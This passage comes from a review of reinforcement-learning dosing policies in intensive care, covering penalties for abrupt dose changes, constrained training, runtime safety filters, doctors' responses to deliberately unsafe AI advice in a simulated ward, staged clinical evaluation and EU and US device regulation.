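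- λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

The York team put its penalty in the training loss, where it may have given the program no direction for improvement. Tumay and colleagues put theirs in the reward, as Festor and colleagues did with the AI Clinician, so ordinary training lowers the value the program assigns to large changes.

For the policy trained on patient records, λ₁ was 1 and λ₂ was 0. A drop from P9 to P4 therefore carried a penalty of 5 points, more than the difference between the worst and best possible hours. The policy can still choose such a step if the predicted benefit over the following hours is large enough. In one simulated case, it raised the pump by five levels at once.

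### What the penalty counts

In the study's main text, the penalty counts only steps larger than two levels, but in the appendix it is the sum of all changes. These invented four-hour sequences show why the difference matters.

| Levels in successive hours | Penalty for steps larger than two | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| P8, P6, P4, P2 | 0 | 6 |
| P8, P2, P2, P2 | 6 | 6 |
| P5, P7, P5, P7 | 0 | 6 |
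| P6, P6, P6, P6 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of all changes, like total variation in the sepsis examples, gives gradual weaning the same penalty as an abrupt drop of the same total size. The version with a threshold can penalise them differently, but it does not penalise a policy that moves the pump up and down by two levels every hour. Neither version penalises a policy that never changes the pump level, although the patient has to come off the pump eventually. Both also penalise an emergency increase as much as an equally large reduction.

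The researchers also penalised choices that were rare in the records. For each combination of patient state and pump level, they calculated

u(s, a) = τ − log p(s, a)

where p estimates how common similar combinations are and τ is a threshold. The program subtracts a multiple of u from the reward, so rare combinations lose points and common ones gain a few. With the study's multiple of 0.005 and an invented threshold of −5, a combination with a log p of −12 loses 0.035 points, and one with a log p of −2 gains 0.015.

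This penalty is meant to keep the policy away from situations where predictions are unreliable. It probably also discourages changes in the pump's level. Doctors usually leave the pump at the same level from one hour to the next, so the current level is the most familiar choice in most states.

### Results in a learned simulator

Nobody used the policy on patients. Tumay and colleagues tested it in a *digital twin*, a neural network that predicts a patient's next hour from the previous hour and the pump level. They ran 1,000 simulations of six hours each and averaged the results of policies trained from five random starts. They compared their method, CORMPO, with the doctors' recorded levels, behavioural cloning and three other learning methods:

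- MBPO adds short simulated stretches of treatment to the real records.
- MOPO does the same but lowers the reward where the simulated results are uncertain.
- SVR lowers the estimated value of choices that the records do not support.

| | Physiological reward | Change penalty | CORMPO's penalty is lower by | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' levels | 0.557 | 1.79 | 99% | 0.053 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.175 | 0.068 | 74% | 0.345 |
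| MBPO | 0.420 | 0.459 | 96% | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 98% | 0.042 |
| SVR | 0.530 | 0.599 | 97% | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | | 0.173 |

Since the levels are whole numbers, each step large enough to count adds between 3 and 7 to the penalty. A score of 0.018 therefore means at most one large step in about 167 simulations. The doctors' score of 1.79 means between 26 and 60 large steps per 100 six-hour periods. Some may have been emergency increases. Others may come from hourly averaging, which can make two separate reductions of two levels within an hour look like one reduction of four.

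The researchers generated artificial training data with a policy that had trained freely in the simulator. This policy made large steps even more often. Its score was 9.26, which means it made more than one large step in an average simulation. When trained on those data, MBPO scored 1.963, MOPO 1.907 and CORMPO 0.285.

The results show that CORMPO rarely makes large steps, but not that the change penalty is the reason. CORMPO adds both the change penalty and the penalty on rare choices to MBPO. When the researchers estimated rarity by a different method, the change score rose about fourteenfold, from 0.018 to 0.258. Behavioural cloning had the second-lowest change score without maximising any reward. In a further test with noisy data, CORMPO kept almost all of its physiological reward, but the researchers had set the weight of the change penalty to zero, so the test did not measure how well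 the penalty works with noisy data.

The simulator is a weak test because it learned from the same collection of patient records as the policy. Those records contain few unstable patients at low pump levels, which is where weaning goes wrong, so the simulator has little basis for predicting what happens to them. Its average error across all measurements was about 50% higher when the pump level changed (7.47) than when it stayed the same (4.90), and a study of level changes needs to predict what happens when the level changes. When the researchers simulated the doctors' own decisions, the physiological reward was mostly higher than in the real records, by up to 60%.

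Tumay and colleagues also chose the penalty weights in this simulator. They picked the version with the best reward among those that beat the other methods on level changes and weaning, so its lead on those measures is partly due to how they selected it. They acknowledge that performance is sensitive to these settings, and they plan to ask intensive care doctors to review their definitions of stability and good weaning. Abiomed, which makes pumps of this kind, partly funded the work.

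### The sepsis study behind the penalty

The heart-pump team adapted its change penalty from *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025). That study trained sepsis policies on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, but it used the penalty only to compare finished policies. It treated a score close to the doctors' as best, whereas the heart-pump study treats a lower score as better. The sepsis study's way of judging scores seems more sensible for a drug that staff have to adjust as the patient's condition changes.

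Yan and colleagues limited their policies in two other ways. They set minimums for the patient's oxygen saturation (92%) and urine output (0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour). They also used a "guardian", a program that learns which combinations of patient state and treatment are familiar from the records and limits how often the policy enters unfamiliar ones during training. The table shows the change scores for vasopressors with and without each kind of limit, compared with the doctors' score of 4.34.

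| | No guardian | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on oxygen or urine | 48.1 | 1.24 |
| Limits on oxygen and urine | 50.5 | 4.34 |

Limits on oxygen and urine output did not steady the doses. With only those limits, the policy spent less time in states with low oxygen or low urine output, but its score was more than eleven times the doctors' score. A policy can satisfy an explicit safety constraint and still change doses sharply if the constraint doesn't limit dose changes.

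The guardian greatly reduced dose changes even though it had no term for them, probably because abrupt changes are unfamiliar. With both kinds of limit, the score exactly matched the doctors', although equal totals can come from different patterns.

### A limit on average cost

The heart-pump policy pays a fixed price for each large step. Yan and colleagues instead used a *constrained objective*, which sets a limit on the total cost:

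maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ κ

- rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t.
- γ is the discount factor.
- Σ adds up the steps of a patient's stay.
- E is the average over patients and over the different ways they might respond.
- κ (kappa) is the highest average cost that the designers allow.

A common way to solve this, Lagrangian optimisation, multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts it from the reward. The program raises the weight when the average cost is above κ and lowers it when the average is below. Designers then choose a limit they can interpret instead of guessing the weight. If each sudden change has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, setting κ at 0.026 would allow 26 sudden changes per 1,000 patients. That is close to the doctors' rate in the York data, if each patient who had a sudden change had only one.

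The limit applies to the average, so it still permits individual violations. If κ is 0.1, a policy may make ten sudden changes among 100 patients. It could give one each to ten patients, or all ten to a single patient. It could also concentrate them among the sickest, who may be least able to tolerate them. The average is 0.1 in every case, and the objective treats these distributions equally unless their rewards differ.

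A low limit does restrict how many patients can have a sudden change. Number the steps from 0. If a patient has a change at or before step H, the discounted cost for that patient is at least γᴴ. It follows that

probability of at least one sudden change by step H ≤ κ / γᴴ

With γ at 0.99, a stay of 18 steps and κ at 0.05, the probability is at most 0.05 / 0.99¹⁷, or about 6%. Yan and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that their policy is likely to stay within familiar states for a set number of steps. Such guarantees depend on how well the learned model predicts patients' responses. If the model is wrong about how often a policy will reach states where it jumps, the true average can exceed the limit.

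Setting κ to zero would forbid sudden dose changes, at least within the model, but a policy can meet that limit without being useful. Fang and colleagues trained a sepsis policy with a hand-written cost function for dangerous doses. The policy never gave vasopressors, so it made no vasopressor changes above 0.75.

They then tried learning the cost from records. They trained a network to assign low costs to doctors' treatment sequences and high costs to artificial sequences, which another program generated by aiming for unrealistically good results. A policy trained with this cost also made no dose changes above 0.75. Its largest change was 0.10, and its highest dose was 0.11.

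Fang and colleagues consider this policy appropriate and not overly conservative, which is hard to accept because its doses never exceed 0.11, and half of the patients in the Seoul trial needed at least 0.68 at some point. The study's figures also conflict. They report a typical difference of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors', but only 0.32 for a policy of giving no drug. Doses of at most 0.11 could increase that difference by no more than 0.11, to 0.43. Unless the two sets of results use different units or different versions of the policy, one of them must be wrong.

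### A filter that checks each recommendation

A runtime filter can prevent violations that remain after training. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) trained a policy with Lagrangian optimisation, then added a filter that checks each action against clinical guidelines before execution. They tested the combination on ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark derived from MIMIC-III.

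A treatment counts as a violation if it breaks one of four constraints drawn from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. With constrained training alone, the policy had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods compared. Adding the filter reduced the rate to 0.41%.

The abstract describes this as a reduction of 97.2%, but a fall from 22.88% to 0.41% is a reduction of 98.2%. The error is small and slightly understates the filter's effect.

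These rates combine all four constraints, so they do not measure sudden dose changes. A filter can stop a sudden change only if one of its rules compares the new dose with the previous one. The benchmark, ICU-Sepsis, is not designed to reveal sudden changes either. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) list it in *MedGym* among the benchmarks that do not test safety over a whole course of treatment. They also point out that patients can become unsafe between measurements, which a filter that acts only at decision times would miss.

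The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, so how it chooses replacements matters almost as much as the policy itself. The trained policy had a 78.4% survival rate in the benchmark, but that figure is for the policy without the filter.

An invented rule for the York grid shows how difficult the choice of replacement can be. Suppose the filter blocks any change above 0.3 and substitutes the permitted dose with the highest Q-value. A patient is on level 1, at 0.04, and the policy recommends level 4, at 0.786. The filter blocks this and recommends level 3, at 0.27, which has the next-highest Q-value. Two problems follow:

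- The Q-value of level 3 assumes that the original policy will make every later decision. It may be high only because the policy expects to move to level 4 at the next step, which the filter will also block. Another dose might be better for a patient who has to stay within the limit.
- Level 3 and level 4 are 0.516 apart, so the filter never allows anyone to reach level 4. If a doctor has already put a patient on level 4, the filter never allows the policy to recommend anything else.

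Training the policy with the filter in place would help with the first problem, because the Q-values would then reflect the limit. Finer dose levels would solve the second problem.

The filter must also use the dose the patient is receiving. If it compares each recommendation with the previous one, and the doctor did not follow the previous one, it can approve a large change in the patient's treatment. The filter also needs a rule for emergencies, when a large change may be right. It could pass such cases to a doctor instead of choosing a dose.

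Yan and colleagues argue that real-time correction is infeasible in medical treatment, so their guardian works only during training. This objection seems weak for software that gives advice every few hours, since a computer can check a dose in a fraction of a second. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* describes another method that enforces hard constraints while a policy runs, with experiments on diabetes and sepsis.

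### Choosing a step instead of a dose

The stepwise design in the October 2025 study by Zou and colleagues lets the policy change the norepinephrine dose only by −0.1, −0.05, 0, +0.05 or +0.1. A second version allows steps of up to 0.2. The researchers added the current dose to the patient's state.

This limit holds at every step for every patient, unlike a limit that only has to be met on average. It is also measured from the dose the patient actually received. If a doctor ignores a recommendation to raise the dose from 0.2 to 0.3, the next step starts from 0.2.

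The limit on each step does not prevent the policy from alternating between +0.1 and −0.1. How quickly the dose can rise also depends on how often the policy makes a decision. The eight steps of 0.1 from no drug to 0.786 take eight hours if the policy decides every hour, but 32 hours with the four-hour bins of the York study. A step size that is cautious at one interval could therefore raise the dose dangerously slowly at a longer one.

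Zou and colleagues keep norepinephrine above zero and no higher than 0.5, so the policy can't take a patient off the drug completely or give a higher dose to someone who needs it. The step limit covers only norepinephrine. The policy makes a separate yes-or-no choice about vasopressin at each step, so it can still switch that drug on and off.

The evidence that such a policy would help patients is weak. The version with steps of up to 0.2 appeared most likely to improve on doctors' decisions, with an estimated 75% probability that its action would have a higher value than the doctors' average. But the researchers calculated this from the network's own Q-values, and the policy selects the actions with the highest Q-values, so its choices will naturally score well by that measure.

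The two stepwise versions also differed widely in how often they recommended vasopressin. The one with smaller steps recommended it 12.4% of the time and the one with larger steps 97.3%, while doctors gave it 38.8% of the time. The researchers had trained the two versions with slightly different settings, so step size may not be the only cause of the difference.

The study's final evaluation used weighted importance sampling and a more detailed reward, but did not include the stepwise design. Its main claim is that policies choosing among fixed dose levels achieved more than three times the improvement of a continuous-dose policy. With ten levels, those policies can still move the dose from 0.025 to 0.475 in a single step.

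### Choosing only when to start

Leaving out the dose narrows the decision further. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy to decide each hour whether patients already on norepinephrine should also start vasopressin.

The rule cannot recommend stopping vasopressin, and the researchers state that it does not cover dosing or weaning. Its advice therefore cannot switch a patient on and off the drug repeatedly. The advice might change from "start" to "do not start" while a doctor is still deciding, but that would not interrupt an infusion already running.

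Some abrupt changes remain possible. Starting vasopressin means going from no drug to whatever dose the staff choose. Staff also control the norepinephrine dose and may reduce it once vasopressin takes effect. The reward includes a point for a lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours, with no limit on how fast the dose falls.

The researchers trained the policy on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

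| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This evidence is more extensive than most sepsis policies have, but it still comes from past records. An unrecorded factor that raised both the odds of following the rule and the odds of survival by about 46% could explain the association. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward other than death equal weight.

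The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive care research, raises further concerns about the reward. Hrishee Vaidya, who also worked on the simulated insulin trial, notes that each hour of survival earns one point and death costs 20. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours therefore gets the same score from these two terms as one who dies there after 44. He adds that the training method can select, without penalty, actions that doctors never took in a given state. Narrowing the decision prevents repeated switching, but the program can still overestimate the benefit of a rarely tried treatment.

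Vaidya also points out that such a narrow rule is harder to test in practice. The decision to start vasopressin interacts with everything else doctors decide in the same hour, including how much norepinephrine to give. If patients in a trial did better or worse under the rule, researchers would need to know how staff had adjusted the other treatments before attributing the result to the timing of vasopressin.

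## Intensive care doctors given unsafe advice, and what is required before clinical use

If a doctor makes the final decision, a dangerous recommendation can harm a patient only when the doctor fails to catch it. In a simulated intensive care ward, doctors stopped 83% of the recommendations that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. The study tested single doses, not sequences of doses.

### Six patients in a simulated ward

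For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Paul Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London recruited 38 doctors with recent intensive care experience. Each doctor entered a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers told the doctors that the program had done well on past records but nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

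Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, whose infections ranged from pneumonia to infected heart valves, and followed the same steps for each one:

1. The doctor examined the patient and chose a fluid rate and a norepinephrine dose for the next hour.
2. The doctor rated their confidence and could ask for a second opinion, usually from a senior colleague.
3. The doctor saw the program's recommendation and chose the doses again.
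4. The doctor decided whether to stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe recommendations, and the first was always safe, to establish some trust in the program. As in the team's 2022 study of the AI Clinician, unsafe meant an extreme overdose or underdose of fluid, vasopressor or both. Specialists who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. That figure comes from a companion paper on where the doctors looked, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024).

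### Doctors stopped most of the unsafe advice

The 38 doctors completed 228 trials, 76 with unsafe advice and 152 with safe advice.

| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The study's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe recommendations, reporting that doctors rejected 92% of them and 29% of safe ones. But the 92% includes cases in which the doctor asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the advice, while the 29% counts only advice that doctors stopped. The researchers assumed that a senior colleague would probably have rejected the unsafe advice, which is reasonable but untested. Doctors failed to stop 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in six of those cases they did not ask for a second opinion either.

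Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the unsafe advice and senior doctors 83%, a difference that could easily be chance. (These two figures don't quite fit the overall 83%, which should lie between them.) Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases against 28%. Including these requests, the figures rise to 94% for junior doctors and 91% for senior doctors. A hospital would therefore lose much of the protection if junior doctors used the program at night with no senior colleague available.

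In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

These results come from favourable conditions. The doctors had no time pressure and no other patients, and they had chosen a dose before they saw the advice. Habli and colleagues pointed out a dilemma in relying on doctors' review as a safeguard. If doctors take the time to form their own opinion, the program adds little, but if they accept its advice blindly, their approval provides no protection.

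Repeated unsafe advice would also give doctors more chances to miss it. If a doctor has an 83% chance of catching each unsafe recommendation, independently of the others, there is a 61% chance that the doctor will miss at least one of five. In practice, a doctor who has caught one mistake may watch more closely for the next.

### The advice changed prescriptions even when doctors rejected it

Doctors changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 trials (46%) after seeing the advice. The vasopressor dose changed by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The fluid dose changed more after safe advice, by 80 millilitres an hour compared with 40 after unsafe advice.

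Festor and colleagues also measured influence as a proportion:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses 0.10, the program recommends 0.60 and the doctor settles on 0.20, the influence is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly, although with only 38 doctors this does not prove that the two were equal. The result suggests a risk, because if doctors move a similar fraction of the way towards any recommendation, the most extreme recommendations will change the dose most.

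Advice that a doctor only partly follows could still cause large dose changes over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a doctor would choose 0.10 at every step, but the program alternates between recommending 0.786 and no drug, and its influence is always 0.2. The doctor then gives about 0.24 and 0.08 in turn. The dose changes by about 0.16 each time, more than the steps of 0.05 to 0.1 that Hospira recommends, although the doctor never accepts the program's advice in full. A count of changes above 0.75 would include none of these.

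The doctors also disagreed widely before they saw any advice, even though they had identical information about each patient. Among the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, Nagendran and colleagues found that the average difference between a doctor's first fluid rate and the group's mean was 217 millilitres an hour. That is almost as large as the 2022 study's threshold for excessive fluid in an overloaded patient, which was 240 millilitres an hour. For the vasopressor, the average difference was only 0.04. A poor fluid recommendation could therefore fall within the normal variation between doctors, but a vasopressor jump of 0.786 would be far outside it.

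### Explanations did not seem to help

Each recommendation appeared on the same screen as four explanations, one of which described the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives. In principle, a doctor might reject a jump to the highest dose after learning that its Q-value was only 0.03 points higher than that of giving no drug.

The eye-tracking results give little support to this hope. Doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the monitor or chart to check the patient's condition. Doctors' later ratings of how useful an explanation was were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

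Nagendran and colleagues caution that 19 doctors were too few to rule out a difference. The design was also a weak test of explanations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not have helped a doctor tell safe advice from unsafe advice. The paper cites an earlier experiment with people who were not doctors, in which both good and bad explanations made advice more influential.

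### Automation bias and less obvious mistakes

The simulation shows that automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's advice, is not overwhelming when the advice is plainly wrong. But the researchers deliberately chose extreme doses to find a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. Doctors may miss subtler errors more often.

The OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a report from Spain in which more than 200 doctors often trusted incorrect treatment recommendations, even when data on patients' recovery contradicted them. This is weaker evidence because the entry is a short AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, but it also suggests that the Imperial result would not hold for every kind of mistake.

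A sudden dose change could be obvious or subtle, depending on what the doctor sees. At least one unsafe recommendation in the simulation, the published example, was a dramatic increase from the current vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The recommended dose was also wrong in itself, and Festor and colleagues did not report results for sudden changes separately. They asked doctors for one decision per patient, so no doctor saw the program recommend the highest dose and then none at the next step.

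Each recommendation in such a pair can look defensible on its own, especially if different doctors see them. A doctor who has just come on shift may see a patient with high blood pressure and advice to stop the vasopressor, which seems sensible unless the doctor knows that the pressure depends on the drug. To test this, researchers could run the same simulation with several decisions per patient and a change of doctor halfway through.

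### Five checks, from past records to a controlled trial

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) recommends testing a policy on past records and in simulation, then running it silently, then using it to give doctors limited advice and, where the risk permits, evaluating it in a controlled study. Each step can reveal something about abrupt dosing that the previous step could not.

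An audit of past records is the cheapest check. Researchers can count jumps and reversals in the recommended doses and test whether a tiny change in blood pressure causes a large change in the recommended dose. A policy that fails the audit needs changing before anyone spends money on a trial. But the audit cannot show whether following the policy would make blood pressure swing repeatedly between high and low.

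*Simulation* can show such a cycle, because each dose affects the virtual patient's next state. Researchers can also simulate rare emergencies and start the policy from a dangerous dose. A physical simulation like the Imperial one also shows how the doctor reacts. Neither kind reproduces the faults in a hospital's live data unless the designers include them.

*Silent running*, or shadow mode, means that the program receives data from current patients but the doctors treating them do not see its advice. This can expose problems that archived data hide. For example, when a nurse flushes the line that measures blood pressure, the monitor may briefly show a false reading of 250. Someone may have removed such a reading from an archive, but in live data it could make the program recommend stopping the vasopressor at once and restarting it at the next step. Silent running can also compare each recommendation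 with the dose at the pump at that minute, which is impossible with data grouped into four-hour bins. But because the doctor still controls the treatment, silent running does not test how the program would respond to the effects of its own advice.

*Supervised use* gradually removes that protection. A doctor sees the advice and may follow it, so an accepted dose changes the real patient's next state and the program's next recommendation. Researchers can see whether nurses reach a high dose in small steps or all at once, and whether doctors accept one half of a jump and reject the other. Zhao says that studies should specify when doctors can override a recommendation and how researchers will analyse the overrides. Dropping overridden recommendations from the results may remove the jumps that worried the doctors.

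*A controlled trial* adds a comparison group. If a fifth of patients in supervised use have a sudden dose change, the program may be responsible, or the patients may be very ill. Randomly assigning some patients to usual care can distinguish between these explanations. If 2.6% of patients have a sudden dose change under usual care, as in the York data, the trial would need nearly 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

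Good early results do not guarantee good results later. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past data and then made outcomes worse in practice. Zhao therefore recommends continuing to monitor doses and overrides after a program enters routine use, with a plan to withdraw it if its behaviour changes. The review also argues that developers should not rely on large penalties alone to enforce absolute clinical limits. Such penalties did not stop the retrained AI Clinician from making unsafe decisions.

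### How far sepsis and insulin systems have got

Of the sepsis policies discussed here, the AI Clinician has come closest to clinical use. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, an official summary of the first hospital study, describes a plan to run the program in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts without showing its output to the doctors on duty. A later registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, reports that the first study tested the program's safety by showing off-duty doctors batches of patient data with identities concealed.

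XP2 was to run the program on bedside computers in four intensive care units. The plan excluded patients for whom doctors had ruled out vasopressors, which would avoid one of the main problems in the 2022 comparison of unsafe decisions. Only experienced doctors could take part, so the study would not show how junior doctors respond. The investigators also left nurses for later studies, although nurses make most of the small dose adjustments.

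The study planned to enrol 64 participants. If all 64 were patients, fewer than two would be expected to have a jump at the doctors' rate of 2.6%, and about 22 at the rate of the original York policy. The study could therefore detect very erratic advice but not a modest increase in jumps. The registry listed June 2023 as the completion date, but Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, and the registry now lists the study's status as unknown. Results from either study do not seem to have been published by October 2026.

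There appears to be no reported controlled trial of any other sepsis dosing policy either. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, says that policies like the AI Clinician still need careful validation and prospective evaluation before deployment. A different kind of sepsis program, which checks whether doctors have carried out a standard set of treatments, has been tested in a randomised trial. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 82.9% of doctors who used it complied, compared with 70.1% of those who did not. Despite the higher compliance, deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not change significantly.

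Insulin dosing has progressed further, though mostly in patients who are much less ill. The review of 50 studies by Frost, Vaidya and Harris counted one human trial of reinforcement learning in type 2 diabetes. Two randomised trials have since tested related systems:

- *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) found that doctors who used a learning-based program to set insulin doses before meals controlled glucose no worse than doctors giving the best usual care.
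- Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, compared a program's doses with those of senior doctors for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the doctors.

According to epocrates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the second trial ran from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8.0 points better. The researchers allowed a deficit of up to 6 points, so this result met their test for being no worse than the doctors. Adverse events did not differ significantly. EMJ's *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?* notes that treatment lasted only five days and that the patients' diabetes was relatively well controlled.

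These trials show that hospitals can test a learned dosing program on patients under supervision, but they are not evidence that an unconstrained policy would be safe in septic shock, where a wrong dose takes effect within minutes. Time in the target range is also a poor measure of how abruptly doses change, because a program can keep glucose within limits on average while making sharp changes to the insulin dose.

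### Medical device law in the EU and the United States

In the European Union, software that recommends a treatment for an individual patient is generally a medical device. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A vasopressor policy would probably belong in class III. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the manufacturer can sell it.

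The EU AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs this kind of outside assessment. The manufacturer must identify foreseeable risks, test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that users be able to guard against automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. But the device regulation already applies.

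US law depends more on whether a doctor can check the advice. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software for health professionals from device regulation, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
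- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A deep Q-network would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because its recommendation comes from 25 numbers that a doctor cannot trace back to medical reasons. The Imperial results also suggest that adding explanations to the screen may not be enough. Software that fails any of the conditions can count as a device under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, and a pump that gave the doses itself could not use this exemption.

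None of these provisions specifically requires a test of dose sequences, but they could cover one indirectly. A manufacturer that has to control foreseeable risks would find it hard to leave out a hazard that the York team described in 2020. The NHS safety standards similarly impose a general duty to make a safety case. UK rules may change, since a national commission published recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare on 10 September 2026.

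Under the AI Act, the manufacturer also chooses the measures and thresholds, as long as they suit the product's purpose. If it chose a test that judged each dose separately, as the one in the 2022 study did, a notified body would have to notice and ask it to test the changes between doses as well.
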